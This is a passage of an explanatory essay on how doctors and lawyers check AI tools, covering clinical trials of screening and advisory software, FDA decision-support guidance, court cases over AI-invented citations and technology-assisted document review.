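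*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary-care sites. The clinics' own staff took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of each retina, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin decided who had the disease. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flagged) was 87.2 per cent, and its specificity (the share without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7 per cent. The preset targets were 85 and 82.5 per cent. The software flagged all 16 people with the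 most advanced form.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the trial's lower sensitivity partly to the clinics' poorer photographs and partly to a stricter reference standard, because the laboratory graders had seen only the images given to the software. A clinic that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected about a quarter as many missed cases as the trial found.

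Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 200 have the disease. The software finds about 174 of them, misses 26, and refers 74 healthy people to a specialist. Of the 752 people told to come back in a year, about 1 in 29 has the disease. That would be a poor result if the alternative were a specialist examining everyone with the same equipment as the reading centre, but many of these patients would otherwise have had no examination. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye found only 33 to 73 per cent of cases by the same standard.

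In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the sale of IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes but had not been diagnosed with retinopathy. Abràmoff founded the company that makes it, but independent grading and preset targets limited how much that interest could affect the result.

Chauffeur use is reasonable here largely because the software does one limited job and rejects photographs it can't use. It prompts the operator to retake a blurred picture or widen the pupil with drops. Even so, 33 of 852 people never got a result. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic needs to refer patients who get no result instead of sending them home.

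The family doctor usually can't judge the photographs, but she can check that the patient belongs to the group the software is authorised for, and she can refer someone with blurred vision whatever the software reports. She also has to know which conditions a negative result doesn't cover. The software did not flag 6 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with changes that can accompany ageing of the retina. It was not designed to detect these, but a patient who hears "negative" may well conclude that her eyes are healthy.

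### One radiologist instead of two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI used software to decide which mammograms still needed two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or reading with AI support.

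In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but they switched on the marks around suspicious spots only after reading the images themselves. For the 1 per cent of examinations with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

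In one trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. With AI, they did 44.2 per cent fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692), and the false-positive rate was practically the same. When the software failed, as it did on 342 examinations, the trial fell back on ordinary double reading.

The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent, as they had set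 out to do, but did not show a decrease. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer between screenings. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round anyway, and some might never have harmed the woman. Sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Hernström and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly, that the extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. It is still unknown whether fewer women will die.

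MASAI is strong evidence for handing software the second reading and the choice of who gets one, but not for letting it clear women on its own, because a radiologist read every examination. The radiologist could check all the evidence the software used, and checking need not take longer than usual. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which readers took about two and a half minutes per case with or without AI. But fourteen of MASAI's sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. Less experienced readers, who are more easily misled by wrong suggestions, might do worse as the only reader.

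ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to testing software alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI as the only reader detected 0.98 times as many (95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Two radiologists also read the same mammograms, and radiologists discussed the flagged cases before recalling anyone. The researchers could therefore calculate what would have happened if AI had done the first reading alone, though no woman's screening actually depended on AI alone.

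### Alerts and risk scores

An alert leaves the decision with the doctor, who can often check it well by examining the patient. But she can't examine everyone the software doesn't flag. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues, reports how a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, performed on 38,455 admissions to a Michigan hospital. The model flagged 18 per cent of the admissions but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

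At that rate, doctors would examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If each examination took ten minutes, they would spend 80 minutes per case, and after a week many would start to dismiss alerts at a glance. Epic has since revised the model, so the figures no longer describe the current product, but they show why it matters that hospitals test a model on their own patients.

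A score for the risk of a heart attack over the coming years is easier to check. The doctor can confirm the blood pressure and smoking history with the patient, and if the result looks odd, she can repeat a measurement next week.

### Language models as advisers

The trials described so far mainly tested diagnosis. Doctors mostly did better with a language model's advice, but they did not clearly beat the model alone, and their answers got worse when the advice contained deliberate errors. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues studied decisions about treatment and further tests. They randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five written cases using either conventional resources alone or conventional resources plus GPT-4. The GPT-4 group scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer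 per case. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone.

Two minutes is easy to spare in an experiment but takes up a good part of a fifteen-minute appointment. In a clinic, the doctor also decides what to type in. If she leaves something out, the model's answer may be wrong, with no warning that anything was missing.

A tool tested in Nairobi avoided some of these problems by checking the clinician's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health. As clinicians filled in the patient's record, a language model reviewed it in the background. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one, which the clinician had to look at before going on. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the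 tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

This arrangement resembles Toyota's Guardian. Clinicians form their own view before they see any advice, and they spend time on the advice only when a light turns yellow or red. A green light can still mislead them if the model makes the same mistake. The result also needs some caution because the raters judged written records, so the tool may have improved the records more than the care. Patients did not report significantly better outcomes, and OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study.

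### Language models that write notes

Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. One product cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5 per cent compared with the control group, while the other made no significant difference. Physicians reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

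The doctor is well placed to check such a note because she took part in the conversation. She will probably notice an invented symptom. An omission is harder to catch, since a note that leaves out a passing remark about chest pain reads as smoothly as one that includes it. Her memory fades too, and if she signs twenty notes at seven in the evening, she may not remember which patient made the remark. If a note used to take five minutes, a saving of 9.5 per cent is about half a minute, which leaves little time to check more carefully than the physicians in the trial did.

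### The FDA's test of independent review

American law uses the doctor's ability to check as a reason to exempt some software from regulation. A medical device falls under the FDA's oversight, and for many devices the maker needs the agency's permission before selling them. Since 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions has not counted as a device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in non-binding guidance:

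- it does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing her judgement;
- it is intended to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

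For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that makers state what the software is for and which data it needs. They should also explain in plain language how it reaches its recommendations, whose data they used to develop it and how well it performed in validation. Each output should show the doctor the relevant facts about her patient and which data are missing. Together, these items come close to what a doctor needs for operational understanding.

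Eye-screening and mammography software count as medical devices because they analyse images. A sepsis alert counts as one partly because a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review its basis, and the FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that estimates the long-term risk of heart disease can be exempt from regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

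A large training set does not satisfy the test. The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The software still counts as a device because the doctor can't see which items in the record it used, how the cases were spread across sites and groups of patients, or which factors drove the recommendation.

### What changed in January 2026

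The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, so makers had to offer a list of options even where only one made sense. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has kept its reading of the law but will no longer enforce it when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. Such software could, for example, suggest a single antibiotic. The revised guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", so makers must judge that for themselves.

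The FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington sees little practical difference and notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". The National Law Review notes that the term could cover many health-care settings. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment. A corrected version of the guidance, dated 29 January, removed leftover wording about time from the third criterion. The guidance mentions AI techniques only in passing, and Covington finds that it leaves unclear how the FDA will treat chatbots for clinicians.

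Without the compulsory list of three drugs to remind her that there are alternatives, a doctor is more likely to accept the single answer she is given. But a list padded with two unsuitable drugs would only have wasted her time.

### Could a busy doctor do the review?

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day for 15 minutes each, and software recommends a treatment for 10 of them. For each recommendation, she needs a minute to compare the software's inputs with the patient's record and another to check how the patient fits the criteria. If she also read the three studies behind each recommendation, and each study took ten minutes, her review would take 32 minutes per recommendation and more than five hours a day.

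She can do much of this work in advance. If all the recommendations come from one published guideline, she can read it and the validation results once, in two hours, and then spend only two minutes per patient, or 20 minutes a day. A busy doctor could meet the FDA's standard this way, at least until the next update.

With a general language model, the doctor can reuse much less of what she learns about the basis for an answer, because its answers about two similar patients may rest on different sources and reasoning. She could check that a cited guideline exists and supports the advice, but in the dermatology experiment, physicians also followed wrong answers more readily when they judged that the citations supported those answers.

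The legal criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do. In its examples, the FDA expects doctors to have enough time and training, and it tells makers only that they may sometimes need to test usability. A product could therefore meet the standard even if most of its users never opened the page that explains the basis for its recommendations. In that case, the product would be exempt from the regulator's review because doctors can check its recommendations, even though they rarely do. This matters little for simple tools, such as warnings about drug interactions, because a doctor can see the basis at once. For more complex tools, a hospital could test whether doctors notice gaps in the basis by giving them cases in which the software lacked an important blood result and counting how many noticed.

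### Who answers for the decision

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The guidance holds doctors responsible for how they use AI and accountable for any harm that results. It says that doctors who follow an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and that failing to apply human judgement to any AI output violates their professional duties. State boards can choose whether to adopt the guidance.

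The rule suits a language model's advice, because the doctor knows the patient and can give reasons. It works poorly for autonomous eye screening, because the FDA authorised that software specifically for clinics where nobody can interpret the photographs. A family doctor can judge whether to use the software on a particular patient, but she can hardly judge its output.

The American Medical Association, the largest association of American doctors, has a separate policy for autonomous AI systems. It says developers should accept liability for misdiagnoses their systems make and carry insurance for it. If an organisation requires doctors to use a system in a way that stops them from reducing the risk, the association wants that organisation to be liable. Courts don't have to follow the policy, but it places responsibility closer to the people who could have prevented the error than a rule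 that always holds the doctor responsible.

### Five recommendations from flight safety

Ong and colleagues, a group of doctors and Lufthansa safety staff, argue that medicine should copy how aviation keeps people competent when they work with automation. They make five recommendations and want doctors to treat AI as a "digital copilot" and remain in command.

Ong and colleagues propose setting aside a quota of unaided cases to measure how well doctors perform without AI. They point out that hospitals eagerly benchmark algorithms but rarely benchmark doctors after their specialist examinations. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease is an exception, as it regularly tests its human graders. Ong and colleagues also suggest tracking how often doctors agree with the tool, but agreement is hard to interpret without the unaided cases, because a doctor who agrees 98 per cent of the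 time may be as good as the tool or may have stopped checking its answers.

Measuring individuals is harder than the recommendation suggests. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 per cent of patients over the long run could, by chance, find them in anywhere from about 22 to 34 per cent of 200 colonoscopies performed without AI. A fall of six points, like the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance in her results. Testing her for an afternoon on old images with known answers would reveal more, at least for tasks that consist of reading images.

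Ong and colleagues want trainees to reason independently first, and suggest restricting AI tools until a doctor has basic clinical competence. They also want schools and hospitals to teach the limits of AI, for example that a language model predicts likely text and can be wrong. This is sensible but probably not enough, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI advice they received contained planted errors.

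Their fourth proposal is to simulate failures. Some eye surgeons already rehearse what to do if the gel inside the eye escapes during cataract surgery. Ong and colleagues would add exercises in which the AI is wrong, followed by a discussion of what each doctor trusted and why. They also suggest unannounced "surprise breaks", when the tool is unavailable. These breaks test whether doctors can work without the tool, but only the exercises with wrong outputs test whether they would notice an error. At the European pilots' rate of 48 simulator hours every three years, a hospital's 500 doctors would spend 8,000 hours a year in simulations, the working time of four or five doctors.

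Finally, they ask for operational understanding, and would judge an explanation by how much it contributes to that understanding. Their best example is a system that adjusts anaesthetic drugs automatically. The anaesthetist knows its operating limits and switches to manual control if the patient drifts outside them. The comparison with flying is close here because a skilled person is present, the limits are known and the patient's response appears quickly.

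Ong and colleagues argue for all five recommendations but did not test them. They concede that patients vary and make their own choices, and that health care has weaker central governance than aviation. These differences affect some parts of medicine far more than others.

### Where the comparison with flying is weakest

Patients vary more than aircraft do. A manufacturer can state the strongest crosswind in which an airliner may land automatically, and the limit holds for every aircraft of that type. A clinical tool's limits depend on many features of the patient at once. Ten yes-or-no features, such as pregnancy or kidney disease, give 1,024 combinations, which is more than the 819 people with complete results in the eye-screening trial. Only 12 of those people were Asian, so the trial provides very little evidence about the software's accuracy for Asian patients. Ong and colleagues add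 that generative AI has no stated limits comparable to those for automatic landing, and they leave open whether engineers can build such limits in.

Unlike pilots and passengers, doctors and patients may disagree on the goal. Suppose software recommends a blood thinner for an 86-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, because it would reduce her risk of a stroke. She watched her sister die of a haemorrhage and would rather accept the stroke risk than a higher risk of bleeding, so the doctor overrides the recommendation. A hospital that judged overrides only against the guideline would count this one as a mistake, although the doctor did the right thing. More accurate software would not remove the need to discuss such preferences with the patient.

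The most serious difference between doctors and pilots is that doctors get less feedback on their decisions. A pilot knows within seconds whether a landing went well, and if it didn't, the recorders show investigators what happened. A doctor who sends a patient home may never learn that another hospital admitted him two days later. In the MASAI trial, the last women joined in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. Without feedback, doctors can't learn which of a tool's outputs to doubt, however long they use it. They do have one advantage over pilots, because many medical decisions can wait while someone repeats a test or asks a colleague.

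The shortage of simulators varies by specialty. Hospitals can rehearse resuscitation and anaesthesia on mannequins, and actors can play patients. A diagnosis that emerges over three weeks, or a patient who forgets to mention a drug, is much harder to simulate. For reading scans, however, an archive of old images with known outcomes is almost as good as a flight simulator, because the reader does exactly what she does at work. A radiology department could therefore adopt most of what Ong and colleagues propose quite soon, while a general practice would first have to find out what happened to its patients.

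## Lawyers, document review and generative AI

A lawyer can check within a minute whether a court case exists, whereas doctors may wait years to learn whether a tool misled them, if they learn at all. The opposing lawyer will probably check too. Yet lawyers have been citing cases invented by software since 2023, and judges have been fining them for it. By 2023, courts had already spent a decade letting lawyers use software to set aside huge numbers of documents that no lawyer would ever read.

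### What a lawyer answers for

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. When a lawyer asks a language model to draft a brief for a tenant facing eviction, the duty of *competence* requires her to know enough about housing law and the tool to do the job properly. The duty of *supervision* makes her responsible for the draft, much as she would be for a trainee's. *Confidentiality* limits what she may enter into the tool about the tenant's debts or illness. *Candour* forbids her to tell the court that a case supports her when it does not, and requires her to correct the mistake if she discovers it later.

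These duties apply whatever software she uses. The law professor Abdi Aidid points out in *Toward an Ethical Human-Computer Division of Labor in Law Practice* (2024) that professional codes deal with harm to clients, the public and the profession, but hardly cover how lawyers carry out their daily tasks.

The ABA's ethics committee applied the duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators often follow the committee. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool they use. They don't have to become experts in AI, and they may draw on someone else's expertise. This is close to operational understanding. The tenant's lawyer should know that a chatbot can invent cases, whether her product searches a real collection of judgments, and what the maker does with the text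 she enters. If the tool learns from that text, she needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information, and a standard sentence in her contract with the client is not enough.

How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, if she wants summaries of a large set of contracts, she may first test the tool on some of them by comparing its summaries with the originals. If the summaries are accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read all the other contracts. But she must fully review a brief before filing it with a court, correcting false citations, misstatements of law and misleading arguments, and adding any controlling authority that the tool left out.

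English judges have set a less flexible rule for legal research. In June 2025, the High Court held in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. These include the National Archives' free database of judgments and the official law reports. Lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research have the same duty. The court quoted guidance for judges that describes AI as a possible reminder of material they would recognise as correct, but a poor way to find new information they can't verify.

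A tax tribunal had suggested that people could reduce the risk by giving the tool better instructions, such as telling it not to answer if it is unsure. The High Court doubted that this would make a material difference.

### How invented cases reached the courts

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers researched the law with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief. When neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find several of the cases it cited, the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them. The lawyer who had done the research asked ChatGPT for their text and filed what it generated.

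The lawyer misunderstood the tool, thinking it was a kind of search engine that could not make up cases. He also failed to check its work independently, asking the same tool to confirm it. His colleague failed to supervise him, signing without reading a single case. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers $5,000. According to Vaquill, a legal-software vendor, Castel found that both had acted in bad faith through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. He might have been more lenient if they had admitted the mistake early.

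In the English case, a homeless man sued Haringey council for not housing him while it reviewed his application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during the review, although the statute says only that it "may". When the council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the claimant's law centre sent it. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

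Nobody established that AI had produced the cases. The barrister denied using it to prepare the document, and the High Court thought that either she had invented the cases deliberately or her denial was untrue. The failure to check them is much clearer. She could have searched the National Archives for free. The law centre had never verified barristers' citations, and its chief executive let the reply go out despite a clear warning from the other side. The barrister claimed that nobody had checked her written work during her second six months of training. Her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision, and the court asked the regulator to look into it.

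The High Court decided a second case in the same judgment. A man claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank had done his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge hearing the application. The solicitor needed only to look up the cases to find these errors. A course on language models might not have helped him, because his client was the one using them.

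Later lawyers have had less excuse for not knowing the risk. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who drafted a brief with the chatbot Claude. A law clerk found made-up quotations in the first draft, but the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

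Large firms have made the same kind of mistake. According to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors. Some were reportedly fake passages attributed to real cases, and the firm described others as clerical.

### How many cases there are

The best available count is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about invented citations and other false material from generative AI, commonly called hallucinations. The database listed 149 decisions in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill. On these figures, the database grew by about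 three decisions a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Its publisher, the Free Law Project, is a non-profit that runs a free database of American court records.

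The true number is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Many invented citations go unnoticed, judges don't mention every one they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. But even a complete count would not show how often lawyers who use AI file false citations, because nobody knows how many briefs they write with it. The growth may come from more careless lawyers, from more lawyers using AI, or from judges who have learned to look for false citations.

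Hicks reports that appeal courts now quote Judge Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and that one federal appeals court has cited Charlotin's database by name. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one American state's court rules that requires people filing documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

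### Cheap checks and costly ones

Checking that a cited case exists and checking that it is cited accurately take very different amounts of work. Hicks matches four kinds of mistake with what can catch them. The table adds missed authorities and gives rough, invented times for a brief that cites 20 cases.

| Mistake | What catches it | Time for the whole brief |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free look-up of its name and number | 20 minutes |
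| A later court overturned it | A citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier cases | 40 minutes |
| It does not support the point | A careful reading of the case | 5 hours |
| The draft gives up a point or drops a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute | Several hours |
| The draft misses a better case | Fresh research | A day or more, with no certainty at the end |

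Even the quickest check can fail if the lawyer does it carelessly. One of the invented cases in *Ayinde* had the reference number of a genuine dispute over a charity's business rates, so a lawyer or program that looked up only the number would have found a real judgment. The lawyer also has to compare the case name, and reading the judgment's first paragraph would settle any doubt.

Software can do much of this work. The Free Law Project's service checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. As such services spread, invented cases should become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be harmful. Blaze News's rough breakdown of the database of AI errors in July 2026 lists about 1,500 invented cases, 750 misrepresented ones and only 30 or so instances of outdated advice. These figures probably reflect what judges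 can easily detect as much as what AI gets wrong. An opponent who can't find a cited case will complain at once, but nobody may ever notice that a brief left out the best argument.

If a tool finds 20 cases, reading them adds no work for a lawyer who would have read them all anyway. But if she used the tool mainly to avoid that reading, checking the cases properly may take up most of the time she saved.

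### Testing legal research tools

Publishers have tried to prevent invented cases by having the software search a collection of real judgments and base its answer on what it finds. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several such products in 2024. Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, appeared in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies in 2025, and UNC Law Library cites it for error rates of 17 to 33 per cent. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it. The rates therefore include many answers that cited a real case for something it did not decide, an error that can't be caught by confirming that the case exists. The products have changed since the tests, so the rates describe earlier versions.

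Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a newer comparison in October 2025. It gave about 200 American legal research questions to three specialised products, ChatGPT and lawyers working without AI. The lawyers scored 69 per cent overall, and the four tools scored between 74 and 78 per cent. The two largest legal publishers did not take part, and the questions were self-contained, so lawyers could not draw on knowledge of their clients.

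Drafting a whole brief is harder. Hicks describes a 2026 test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which models wrote briefs for real American cases. Even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points, abandoned strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Harvey has a commercial interest in the subject, but these findings do little to promote its products.

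In a randomised trial reported in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six legal tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter. The students worked with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with a legal tool called Vincent AI that searches real sources, or without AI. Both tools made students considerably faster on most tasks and improved the quality of much of their work. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI. The trial supports using a tool that retrieves real sources. Unlike in some medical trials, the researchers did not plant errors, so the results can't show how well the students would catch a plausible misreading of a real case.

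### Recall and precision in document review

In a lawsuit, each side usually has to search its own records and hand over the documents relevant to the dispute. This process is called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England. A large company may have millions of emails to search. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from the labels and ranks the rest. The lawyers correct its mistakes and the software ranks the documents again, until few new relevant ones turn up. The lawyers then set the low-ranked documents aside.

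*Recall* and *precision* measure the result of the search. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant. The software selects 6,000, and 4,000 of these are relevant.

recall = 4,000 / 5,000 = 80%

precision = 4,000 / 6,000 ≈ 67%

Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here. Software that labelled every document irrelevant would be 95 per cent accurate and find nothing.

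In practice, the lawyers don't know that there are 5,000 relevant documents, so they have to estimate the number. They read the 6,000 that the software selected and find 4,000 relevant ones. They then read a random sample of 2,000 from the 94,000 it set aside. If 21 of these are relevant, the 94,000 probably contain about 987 relevant documents (21 / 2,000 × 94,000), which puts recall at 4,000 / 4,987, or again about 80 per cent. Because of sampling error, the true figure may lie anywhere between about 73 and 87 per cent. Reading these 8,000 documents at one a minute takes 133 hours, plus the time spent training the software, compared with 1,667 hours for the entire collection.

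### Why courts accepted a classifier that lawyers did not understand

Lawyers had good reason to doubt keyword searches and fully manual review. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron studied a lawsuit over a railway accident in which lawyers searched about 40,000 documents with keywords. The lawyers believed they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found about a fifth. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared technology-assisted review with people reading every document. Recall, the share of relevant documents found, averaged 77 per cent with the software and 59 per cent without it. Precision, the share of selected documents that were relevant, averaged 85 per cent with the software and 32 per cent without it. Grossman and Cormack had picked two of the most successful teams from a research competition to represent the software, so ordinary users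 might have done worse.

The following year, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Judge Andrew Peck became the first American judge to approve the method in a published decision. He cared less about how the vendor's software worked than about whether it found relevant documents with reasonably high recall and precision. An English court approved the method in 2016, in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*, for a case with more than three million documents. In *Ayinde*, the High Court severely criticised unchecked legal research, but it also called AI a useful tool in litigation and gave large disclosure exercises as an example.

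Lawyers make chauffeur use of the classifier when they discard documents that nobody has read. This was acceptable mainly because they could measure the classifier's results on the documents in dispute, without relying on the vendor's tests of another collection. The law also requires only a reasonable and proportionate search, which allows for some missed documents. The other side can question the method and the sample before the case goes on. Lawyers still decide what counts as relevant, and they usually read the documents the software selects before handing them over.

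Recall counts every document equally, although one email among the thousand missed might decide the case. Lawyers therefore also question witnesses and search separately for the people and dates that matter most. They take more care with confidential correspondence between lawyer and client, where one mistake can do serious damage. The accuracy of the recall estimate also depends on how well people label the sample. Lawyers now use language models for the same sorting and can test them in the same way, because measuring recall does not depend on how the software works.

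Sampling works much less well for checking the citations in a brief. If 1 of 20 citations is false and a lawyer checks 5 at random, she has a 25 per cent chance of finding it. She presents every citation to the court as genuine, so it is not good enough for 95 per cent of them to be real, and checking all 20 takes only minutes.

### Dividing legal work by its tolerance of error

Aidid offers a general way to decide where errors matter, by distinguishing *deterministic* tools from *probabilistic* ones. A deterministic tool, such as a word processor, gives the same result each time, while a probabilistic tool's output can vary for the same input. Users see at once when a word processor fails. A language model can fail in many ways, from clumsy prose to an invented case, and some of them are hard to spot. The lawyers in *Mata* used a probabilistic tool for a job that an ordinary database search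 would have done better.

Aidid argues that lawyers should tolerate more errors from probabilistic tools, as long as they catch the errors in time. A *processual error* happens while the work is in progress, as when a tool drafts a contract clause that gives a party the wrong rights. It becomes an *ultimate error* if the lawyer passes the clause on to the client, and only ultimate errors breach the lawyer's duties. Aidid compares the tool to a junior lawyer, whose senior colleague expects imperfect drafts and reviews them before they leave the office.

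This fits the way lawyers already work, and it allows them to use a tool that is often wrong. The tenant's lawyer could let a chatbot suggest ten arguments, discard seven and lose very little. But this works only if she catches the errors, and Aidid acknowledges that a senior lawyer often can't judge a junior's conclusions without going through the sources herself. Instead, she relies on the firm's hiring and other checks, and on her experience of the junior. She has weaker grounds for trusting a language model, because a junior who cites a case has normally read it and can explain why it helps.

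The distinction between deterministic and probabilistic tools also fits document review poorly. A trained classifier may give the same email the same score every time and still be wrong, and the mistake won't be as obvious as a stuck key. Courts accepted these classifiers because lawyers could estimate how many errors they made, which matters more in document review than whether the output varies.

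### Passengers and pilots

Ralph Losey, an American lawyer who has long specialised in electronic discovery, thinks lawyers need to understand more about their tools. In *Five Faces of the Black Box*, Losey (2026) argues that lawyers who can't at least partly explain how an AI assistant reached a conclusion don't understand what they are relying on. He says they must learn how the machine works if they are to direct it instead of just following it. He explains language models at five levels, from a guessing game for children to the calculations a model uses to weigh each word against the others.

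Some of this knowledge is clearly useful. A model that has learned how Florida cases are usually named and cited can produce *Brown v. State*, which looks like a real case because it follows the pattern. A lawyer who knows this won't take a correct format as a sign that the case exists. Losey also explains that a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so it may lose facts from the beginning of a long conversation. The lawyer can then repeat the important ones.

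Losey's more technical explanations seem less necessary. Knowing how a model weighs words would not have told the solicitor in the Qatar case which 18 of his 45 citations were false. Losey writes that nobody can trace a single output through a model's billions of connections, and that lawyers must judge AI by its results instead of its process. He therefore demands less than he first appears to. The parts most useful to a lawyer explain how the tool fails and what to verify, much like the reasonable understanding in Opinion 512.

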